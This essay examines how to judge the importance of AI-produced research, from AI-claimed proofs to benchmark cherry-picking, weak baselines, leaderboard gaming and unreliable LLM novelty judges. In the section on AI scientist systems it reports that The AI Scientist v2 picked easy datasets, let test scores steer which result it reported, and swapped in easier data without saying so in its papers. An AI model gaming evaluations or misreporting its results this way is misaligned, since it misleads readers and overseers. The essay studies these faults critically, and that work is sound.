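On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that, for every exponent above 1, the number of pairs is below n raised to that power once n is large enough. The model found arrangements with more pairs than this limit allows by using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

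OpenAI published comments from nine mathematicians with the result. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals* and the journal had asked for his quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". OpenAI chose to release these comments, so they deserve some of the caution that applies to QED's ratings. But within days mathematicians had used related techniques on other important problems. Four of them, including Bloom, disproved a real-number version of the sum-product conjecture, another old question of Erdős's. This later work is better evidence of the result's significance than any comment, because it shows that other people found the method worth using.

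In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. The counterexample is a map of degree 7 in three complex dimensions that sends different points to the same place. It also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. However, Liu writes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

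The Riemann hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part exactly 1/2. One family of manuscripts in OpenAI's October release proved a weaker statement, known as a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zeros have real part above 7/8. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts were able to work through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering".

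On 20 November, Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several different proof-checking programs. The proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up without an external force came out the same day and got much less attention than it would have in any other week.

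Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs mean that no method with polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the most important in computational complexity of the year so far.

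Readers don't have to rely on an AI company's claims to judge the importance of several of these problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute put the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes on its prize list in 2000, before language models could prove theorems. By then, number theorists had spent decades proving theorems that assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis. There is no comparable evidence that problem 397 is important.

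### Calling a problem minor because a machine solved it

The opposite error is to treat an AI system's success on a problem as evidence that the problem never mattered. Anyone who does this can keep believing that AI proves only minor results, because they will call any problem minor once AI solves it. This can be tempting, especially since the low ratings of early 2026 were mostly fair and people had learned to expect that AI results would look less impressive on closer inspection.

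One way to check whether a reassessment is fair is to ask whether it would be the same for a human author. Gowers's opinion of the unit distance paper passes this test, since he imagined a person submitting it. Feng and colleagues' low opinion of their own results also passes, since they say nobody would have noticed the results if humans had found them. So does Goldberg's complaint that the Jacobian counterexample teaches mathematicians little.

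Another way to judge a problem's importance is to check what people said about it before it was solved. Erdős's prizes are useful evidence because he set them without knowing who or what would win them. Specialists in the Jacobian conjecture can fairly say now that the two-dimensional case was the one that mattered if they were already writing this before July. If they started saying it only after the counterexample appeared, the change needs some other explanation.

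New information can justify changing one's mind about a problem, but mostly about its difficulty rather than its importance. When a one-line identity settles a problem, the problem was easier than its age suggested, but the answer may still be useful. A short proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have the same consequences for prime numbers as a long one, and mathematicians would probably prefer it. Problem 397 is minor because nothing else seems to depend on the answer, and that was true before any AI system worked on it.

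Some criticism that sounds like downgrading is about the proof, not the problem. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, accept that the Riemann hypothesis is widely regarded as the most important problem in mathematics. They object that a proof should give people insight and that this one gives none. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community, making a similar point: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

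Thurston, and later Weatherall and Wolfson, asked for understanding years before the Riemann proof, so nobody invented this standard to belittle Claude. But De Toffoli and Duede go further and make understanding part of the definition of a proof, which their essay's introduction calls a "radical new definition". This makes the criticism look stronger than it is, because number theorists can rely on the theorem whether or not they call the Lean file a proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) contrasts mathematics with Go, a contest between people, since a theorem stays proved and others can build on it.

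Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and improving proofs. He proposed this in a public lecture in the summer of 2026, months before the Riemann proof. The change would lower the credit for both human and machine proofs. It concerns what to reward in future, and is no reason to think that the Riemann hypothesis mattered less than people had supposed.

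People can also lose interest in a problem without thinking it unimportant. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore" now that AI solves them. That sensible decision about his own time doesn't imply a judgement on the unit distance conjecture.

The hardest case is the September proof of blow-up in a fluid with an external force. Liu writes that people expected this version to be much easier than the unforced one and that it is less interesting. Specialists had good reason to say that the proof did not answer their question, even though the official problem statement allowed a force. They should apply the same standard to the proof of 20 November, which answers the question they said they cared about.

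## How can the choice of benchmark or baseline inflate a correct result?

Rerunning a program can confirm its score, but its authors still choose the benchmarks (standard tests, usually datasets with known answers), the baseline and which attempts to report. These choices can make a method look much better than it is, even if every number in the paper is right.

### Four wins out of four

Suppose that a new method is exactly as good as its rival, so it wins on any given benchmark with probability one half. Its authors try it on 20 benchmarks and report four. If they pick the four before seeing any results, they have a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four. If they pick afterwards, the method only needs to win at least four of the 20. The probability that it wins three or fewer is

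$$\frac{\binom{20}{0}+\binom{20}{1}+\binom{20}{2}+\binom{20}{3}}{2^{20}} = \frac{1+20+190+1140}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0013,$$

so the authors can report four wins out of four 99.9 per cent of the time. Even a clearly worse method, with a 30 per cent chance of winning on each benchmark, would give them four wins 89 per cent of the time.

This assumes that results on different benchmarks are independent. Real benchmarks often resemble one another, so a bad method could lose on nearly all of them. But authors can adjust their method's settings and try again, which gives them more than 20 chances.

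*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates the trick on real data. The archive holds datasets for classifying time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heartbeats. A simple baseline compares two series point by point. The paper's "new" method removes the first quarter of every series and then makes the same comparison. It beat the baseline on all 20 datasets first reported, but results on the whole archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. A reader who saw only the 20 wins couldn't tell whether the authors chose the datasets before or after running the tests.

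In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much freedom this kind of choice gives. They ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then looked for the subsets of datasets that made each method look good. There are more than 700 ways to choose four of the datasets, and papers in this field typically use three to six.

| Datasets chosen | Methods that could come first | Methods that could come in the top three |
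|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

With six datasets, 77 per cent of the methods could still reach the top three. Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but could come first on a set of five chosen to favour it. Exponential smoothing, a much older statistical method, was more consistently near the top.

These figures show what authors could do, not how often they do it. Roque and colleagues count accidental selection as cherry-picking too.

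### Weak baselines

Better evidence of what researchers actually do comes from work on partial differential equations, which describe things like the flow of air over a wing. Engineers have spent decades improving numerical programs that solve these equations approximately. Many recent papers report that a neural network does the same job faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 papers that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard solver on equations related to fluids. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, and 60 of the 76 (79 per cent) used a weak baseline.

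One common mistake was to compare speeds at different levels of accuracy. In an invented example, a standard solver takes 100 seconds to get within 0.1 per cent of the right answer, and a neural network takes 2 seconds to get within 1 per cent. Both timings are correct, and the network is 50 times faster. But if the standard solver needs only 1 second to get within 1 per cent, it is twice as fast as the network at equal accuracy.

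The other mistake was comparing against a slow solver when much faster ones existed. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. In one paper, a network that had been 12 times faster than its original baseline was 35 to 500 times slower than the stronger one. In another, a thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold. They mostly chose highly cited papers and simple equations for these reruns, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The 79 per cent figure covers all 76 papers but depends on their own grading, though they gave papers a pass when unsure.

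They also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. Researchers who use physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique, generally know that standard solvers are faster, but only 12 per cent of a sample of 60 papers on the technique compared speeds anywhere in the text. Only 8 per cent mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80 per cent of the 76 papers that claimed to win. This contrast is less telling, because it partly reflects the fact that only papers that compared speeds somewhere could be among the 76.

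McGreivy and Hakim don't think most of these researchers were trying to deceive anyone. Many lacked experience with numerical solvers and were looking for ways machine learning could be useful. Papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements, so a researcher who compares more carefully will often have a less exciting result to publish.

### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

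Developers can also choose among versions of their own system. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having the public vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4.

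Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. If that is the usual 95 per cent margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

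Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena's *Our response* disputes some of their claims and argues that the bias quickly disappears as people cast new votes. Arena promises that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has 2,000 new votes. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public replies didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep the best.

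Fresh votes should remove the advantage that comes from luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version that suits Arena's voters best, which may not be the best model for other purposes. Singh and colleagues found that when they made Arena data 70 per cent of a model's training mix, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks.

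### How two AI scientist systems choose

An automated research system can make all these choices thousands of times with nobody watching. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to plan experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper.

The researchers invented a task so that the models could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of symbols with various shapes and colours, and it is accepted if it satisfies a hidden rule. For example, a row might need exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. They made 20 datasets, each harder than the one before because it had a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. They gave the datasets random names, shuffled them for every run, and asked the system to choose four.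 The system could not see the difficulty levels, but it could see the best earlier score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones.

Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4 per cent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The order was random, so this was a shortcut rather than gaming. The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy datasets when it could see the earlier scores, with 47.1 per cent of its selections coming from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18.0 per cent when it couldn't see them.

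Luo and colleagues report that neither system favoured benchmarks on which its own method did well. This offers limited reassurance, because both systems chose their benchmarks before running any experiments and so had no results to guide them. They were also instructed to explain how the benchmarks matched "your algorithm's strengths", which may have encouraged The AI Scientist v2 to pick easy ones.

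Another test looked for systems that peeked at the test answers. The researchers made 20 or 30 per cent of the answers wrong, so a method that didn't peek should score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent. They found no peeking. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of its 20 runs, and scored 100 per cent in three of them, because it had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset. Agent Laboratory also did this in two runs. The finished papers didn't always mention the switch, so readers would have mistaken a score on one dataset for a score on another.

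The systems did better than expected when they could choose between metrics. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, then corrupted the test data so that one gave a lower score. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When the shape-weighted measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in just over half its runs and often substituted a different measure. The researchers saw no deliberate misuse, though they had only ten runs for each combination of measure order and corrupted data.

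The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to report. Researchers normally fit a method to training data, use separate validation data to choose between versions, and use test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. Each figure below comes from 200 trials.

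| System and test scores | Chose the best on training and validation data | Chose the worst on training and validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Both systems let test results influence the choice, but the influence was much stronger in The AI Scientist v2. The winning experiment's score may be reproducible, but it is the best of five, and a reader will assume it was the only one. Developers could prevent this by hiding the test results until the system has chosen. A more capable language model wouldn't necessarily help, since the problem comes partly from the information the system gives the model.

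### Can an auditor find the selection?

A paper that reports only the winning experiment gives a reviewer little chance of noticing the others. Luo and colleagues tested this by using a Gemini model as an auditor and telling it what faults to look for. For each of four kinds of fault, they used 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74 per cent when it also had the logs and code.

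Accuracy in detecting selection by test results rose from 53.5 to 70 per cent. The logs help because they record all the experiments attempted, including those left out of the paper. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with AI-generated research.

This seems worth doing, but an auditor of this quality couldn't reject papers on its own. Even with the logs, it caught 78 per cent of the projects that had a fault and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of those that didn't. If one paper in ten had a fault, it would flag about 78 faulty papers and 270 sound ones in every thousand, so most of the papers it flagged would be sound. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Logs also help only if they are complete, and someone could run a system 20 times and submit only the paper and logs from the best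 run.

Many newer systems don't release the records that such an audit needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research, a few of them older than today's language models. Of these, 83 per cent released code, but only 38 per cent released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The survey didn't repeat Luo and colleagues' experiments, so it can't show whether newer systems choose more honestly. Luo and colleagues used language models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well behave differently.

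### The count of new crystals

A headline count can exaggerate importance without any comparison to a rival method. In November 2023, Merchant and Cubuk announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that GNoME, an AI tool from Google DeepMind, had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones. A crystal counts as stable here if its calculated energy is low enough that it shouldn't break down into other compounds. The accompanying paper in *Nature* called this a tenfold increase in the stable materials known to humanity.

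In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) welcomed the approach but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They noted that most breakthroughs in their field come from exploring known compounds, so a tenfold larger collection would be very valuable if its entries were real and distinct.

Their main objection concerns disorder. One entry, TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, combines cobalt with terbium, holmium and thulium. Those three metals are so similar that in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions. The calculation in effect assumes a temperature of absolute zero, where this mixing does not make the crystal more stable, so it assigns each metal its own positions and produces what looks like a new structure. Without that ordering, the entry belongs to a known family with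 three rare-earth atoms for each cobalt atom. There are 55 ways to divide 12 positions among three metals if each gets at least one, so a program could turn this one family into 55 "new" formulas before trying any other metals.

Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten of the 384,870 stable entries at random, and matched all ten to known structures in the main experimental database. Even though the sample is small, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of ten matches out of ten if fewer than about 74 per cent of all the stable entries had one. Most of the ten had different elements in the same arrangement as the known structure, so a match doesn't mean that the compound itself was known. In one case, they were impressed that the method had found a new composition for a familiar type of alloy. But 41,667 of the stable entries, or 11 per cent, contain highly radioactive elements such as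 actinium and plutonium, so they are unlikely to have much practical use.

Later work supports the point about disorder. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) uses a machine-learning model, rather than experiments, to estimate that 80 to 84 per cent of GNoME's compounds would be disordered in reality. For compounds of three elements, the estimate is 59 to 65 per cent, compared with 35 to 39 per cent in the rival Alexandria database. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that an automatic search found a known disordered parent for only 0.73 per cent of a GNoME sample. It treats this figure as a minimum because many disordered phases are missing from the databases, and says that manual inspection linked many more entries to plausible parents.

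The same problem has affected MatterGen, a later AI model that generates crystal structures. It had an experimental success with a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) reports that a reanalysis argued this was a known disordered material.

Duplicates have attracted more attention. *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (2025), in *Chemical & Engineering News*, reported calls for the *Nature* paper's retraction after Vitaliy Kurlin and colleagues found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's database. Removing them would lower the count by less than half a per cent. Kurlin's group also classed more than 10 per cent of the stable structures as possible near-duplicates of existing crystals, often with an atom or two replaced. Whether to subtract those depends on what counts as the same crystal, and the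 rule chosen can change a count greatly. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026), which describes a collection of 14.6 million structures, reports that one automatic test of sameness would have merged 126,578 distinct mineral frameworks into 281.

The word "novel" was also a problem in a companion paper, which shared some authors with the GNoME paper and described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tried to make predicted compounds. In 2026, *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, acknowledged concerns about whether the laboratory had identified its products correctly and whether they were new. According to a summary by Briefly, the correction confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Kurlin, in *Duplicate dilemma*, adds that the correction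 removed almost every use of "novel" and "discovery", though he is a party to the wider dispute.

Even a correct count of new, stable crystals wouldn't show how many are worth making. Cheetham told 404 Media that if he wanted a material for a particular function, "I wouldn't comb through more than 2 million new compositions". Chemists need a way to narrow the list. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a model to predict which of 554,054 GNoME structures chemists could make, and the model selected 92,310. Researchers had recently made 17 of GNoME's structures, so some of the predictions were sound. But the model can't handle disordered compounds, which may make up most of the database.

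## Can human or AI reviewers recognise novelty and significance?

Someone has to sort through the many crystals, theorems and programs now being produced. In research, peer reviewers do most of this work, reading papers and proposals and judging whether they are sound, new and worthwhile. Developers of AI research systems increasingly use LLM judges for it too.

### Human reviewers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, so each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. If both had chosen papers at random at the same acceptance rates, they would have agreed to accept about 11. The reviewers were therefore detecting something in the papers, but whether a paper near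 the top was accepted still depended heavily on luck.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, followed up the papers seven years later in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. The scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this contrast may be statistical, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see. Citations are also a doubtful measure of importance.

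NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, again with a tenth of its submissions. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of papers, and that rerunning the review would have changed about half of the accepted papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues think a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

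Acceptance also depends on whether a paper is sound and clear, so these figures don't isolate judgements of importance. Other experiments show more directly how a signal unrelated to a paper's content can change reviewers' verdicts. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only the colleague's name.

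Kimmo Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012) tested whether adding meaningless mathematics to an abstract makes the research seem better. Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research to judge the quality of two published studies, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. For each participant, Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts that presented a mathematical model and its equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the added sentence higher.

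People with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not show the effect. This suggests that the equation impressed mainly those who couldn't tell it was meaningless. The participants were not refereeing papers in their own fields, so the experiment doesn't show that referees for a sociology journal would be misled in the same way. But reviewers often have to judge work partly outside their training, especially when a paper combines two fields.

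Novelty itself can count against a proposal. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned grant proposals to evaluators at a medical school, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals received lower scores, as did proposals close to the evaluator's own field. An applicant who wants a good score may therefore do best with an idea that is only modestly novel.

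### Ideas written by AI

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write an idea on one of seven topics, and had a language model write ideas on the same topics. A third set contained model-written ideas that one of the researchers had picked by hand. They used a model to put all the ideas into a similar style, so that reviewers couldn't easily tell them apart. Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas without knowing who or what had written them. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the human ideas averaged 4.84, the AI ideas 5.64 and the hand-picked AI ideas 5.81. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

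The reviewers often disagreed with one another. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed with those choices only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the people who wrote the human ideas thought of them on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea only slightly above the middle of their own past ideas.

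In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then tested the ideas by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from either a person or the model, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a four-page paper on the results, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

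This experiment is the most useful of the group because it compares opinions of the same idea before and after somebody tried it. Its 43 projects are too few to show that the human ideas were clearly better. The AI ideas didn't lose only because they failed to work, since reviewers of a finished paper can also see weak comparisons and missing tests that aren't visible in a proposal. But a funder or an automated research system has only the proposal when it chooses what to do next.

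An idea can also look novel because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 50 AI-generated research documents to 13 experts and asked them to look for each document's source. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed these cases. None of the documents credited the source, and automatic plagiarism detectors did badly at finding such copying because it reuses the idea in different words.

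Ordinary reviewers don't assume that an idea is copied, so they would probably catch fewer cases of copying. The copying may also be unintentional. The Google team warned of such "subconscious plagiarism" in a model's answers to Erdős's problems.

Reviewers who see ideas one at a time will also miss repetition. Si and colleagues had their model write 4,000 ideas for each topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined the variety of 45,000 ideas from ten models. Ideas that a model wrote from the same set of papers were 5.6 to 17.9 per cent less varied than ideas it wrote without any papers. Supplying several different sets usually made the whole collection of ideas more varied. Average novelty scores barely changed, so a developer who reports only that average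 could hide the fact that a system keeps producing the same idea.

### A change of prompt, a change of verdict

An LLM judge costs much less than 79 experts, and many systems that generate research ideas include one built by their developers. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such judges are.

Sternlicht and colleagues took their labels from reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. A language model extracted the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed that a contribution was new. An idea counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with a rating in the top tenth of its area. It counted as less novel if the reverse held on every point. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. They also asked Claude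 Sonnet 4.5 for 154 ideas, giving it only the name of a research area, and assumed that each would be less novel than the highly rated human idea they paired it with.

These cases should be easy to judge because they come from opposite ends of the ratings. In the pairwise test, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose which of two ideas was more novel. Sternlicht and colleagues asked each model up to six times, presenting the ideas in both orders, and took the majority answer.

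Small changes to the prompt had large effects. One version said that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. This change alone reversed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8 per cent of the pairs that included an AI-written idea. Its accuracy was 52.6 points lower without the mention of reviewers, and fell below 50 per cent. Two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so the reversals show that GPT-5.4 made errors whether or not the labels are correct.

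Most judges were less erratic than GPT-5.4. But a prompt change that improved one judge could make another worse, so there is no safe prompt to recommend. The instability persisted when Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea in the same format, so differences in writing style don't explain it.

Sternlicht and colleagues' standard prompt told judges not to give credit for stringing common methods together. When they removed that warning, every judge did worse on pairs with AI-written ideas, while pairs of human ideas were mostly unaffected. They suggest that AI-written ideas rely more on this kind of combination. Judges apparently have to be told that combining known methods isn't necessarily inventive. Similarly, a formula that rewards breadth gave credit to a theorem about 17, sine, groups and graphs.

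Searching the literature did not fix the problem. In one case they examined closely, the judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then dismissed it after reading papers that presented each concept separately. In another, it had recognised that a combination was routine, then called it novel because none of the papers it was shown contained the whole combination. They also gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unlimited web searches. It cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6, which had only five abstracts to read, and scored 11 points lower. Two specialised novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

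Sternlicht and colleagues also used the judges for their usual purpose, comparing two systems that generate ideas. Changing the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average, and moved one system's share of wins by up to 29 points. A developer who tries several reasonable prompts and reports the most favourable result could therefore turn a tie into a clear win. Authors have the same freedom when they choose four benchmarks out of 20, but readers are even less likely to notice the choice of prompt, because few would think a prompt needs justifying.

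The test's "novel" ideas also had high ratings overall, so a judge could do well by recognising good papers without recognising novelty. A computer science professor checked 30 of the pairs, including 25 that Opus 4.6 had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time. This supports the labels, but it is one person's opinion.

### Ideas that nobody calls unoriginal

Another fault appears when models give scores instead of making comparisons. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, collected 1,381 ideas from ICLR submissions of 2022 and 2023 whose reviewers had roughly agreed about novelty. They converted the reviewers' scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models, including GPT-5, the newest, then rated the 277 ideas set aside for testing, using the titles and abstracts of related papers.

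No model correctly identified any idea in the "not novel" group. They mostly answered 3 or 4. The best overall result was GPT-5's macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, lower than the 18.5 or so that a program picking scores at random would get. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five groups, and a group's F1 score falls both when a judge misses members of the group and when it wrongly puts others there. The models' scores were off by about one point on average, and all of them had a larger average error than the 0.86 a program would get by always answering 3.

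The models gave much better reasons than scores. They reproduced most of the reviewers' points about what was already known, and made up very little. An editor might well trust one of these assessments despite its wrong verdict, because the argument would be sound and specific.

Part of the failure may come from how Schopf and Färber built the scale. The reviewers had rated "novelty and significance" together, on a different scale, and the lowest group contained only 15 test ideas. The models were told that a score of 1 means every aspect of an idea already exists in earlier work. Few conference submissions, even dull ones, meet this definition, so a model that took it literally would seldom give a 1.

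Even so, other tests have found similar leniency. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge if research proposals are methodologically sound, which is closer to correctness than to importance. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught 5.4 per cent of the weak proposals and passed all the strong ones. A harsher prompt raised the first figure to 55.6 per cent, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the strong proposals. The harsher prompt did help the model tell good proposals from bad ones, though harsher prompts won't necessarily do so. It also raised the pass mark, so whoever writes the prompt decides how strict the model is.

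### Comparing ideas with later papers

All of these tests treat some person's opinion as the right answer. In *HINDSIGHT*, Bo Jiang (2026) tried to judge ideas by what was later published instead. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 200 ideas in ten areas of AI. For 100 of them, it started from a real paper and could look up others published before June 2023. For the other 100, it received only a topic name. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025 for ones similar to the ideas.

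A program turned each idea and each paper into a list of numbers that represents its content, and counted them as a match if the lists were similar enough. Each paper p has an impact score

$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p),$$

where $\hat{c}$ is its citation count, scaled so that the most cited paper gets 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 if not. An idea receives the score of its best match, or 0 if nothing matches.

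An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two sets nearly the same average overall marks, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. But the ideas based on the literature averaged 0.297 on Jiang's measure, about 2.5 times the average of 0.119 for the others. Among the 100 literature-based ideas, those that the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on Jiang's measure, with a correlation of −0.29. For the other 100 the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be chance.

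Jiang concludes that the judge overrates ideas that sound novel. It gave 8 out of 10 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for aligning several AI agents, which matched no later paper. A proposal about making image generators more efficient got a lower mark for being incremental, though a real paper later did something similar. Jiang warns that optimising a system for such marks may produce ideas that are impressive but empty.

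The test is a good idea, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The literature-based ideas had a median score of 0.403. Almost all of that must be the 0.4 for a leading conference, with citations adding 0.003. So the 2.5-fold gap mostly reflects how many ideas had at least one conference paper among their nearest neighbours, and is little evidence of how influential those papers were.

An idea can also easily match the topic of a later paper without foresight. An idea that starts from a real paper uses the vocabulary of real papers, and in a crowded field somebody will soon publish something close to it. The gap ranges from 1.1-fold at a loose matching threshold to 3.8-fold at a strict one.

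The negative correlation is harder still to interpret. An idea that many other groups are about to have is very likely to find a match but isn't very novel, so even a perfect judge of novelty might disagree with this measure. Jiang acknowledges that the measure rewards conformity and could give a revolutionary idea a score of zero. A correlation of −0.29 also leaves more than 90 per cent of the variation unexplained, and it comes from one judge that was already old by 2026.

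The dates are also a problem. The language model that wrote the ideas had training data up to December 2023, six months after the supposed cutoff, so that data may have included some of the papers the model was credited with predicting. Jiang's leading example of a successful prediction matches IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators, which came out in August 2023.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies a related test to whole research communities instead of single papers. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what researchers in four fields went on to do. The agents fell well short, and making the set of proposals up to 17 times larger did not close the gap. They were better at identifying a community's research directions than at turning them into the specific approaches it pursued. This finding is more informative than a match on topic, but the test still treats researchers'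 choices as the standard of good taste.

### Matching the preferences of safety researchers

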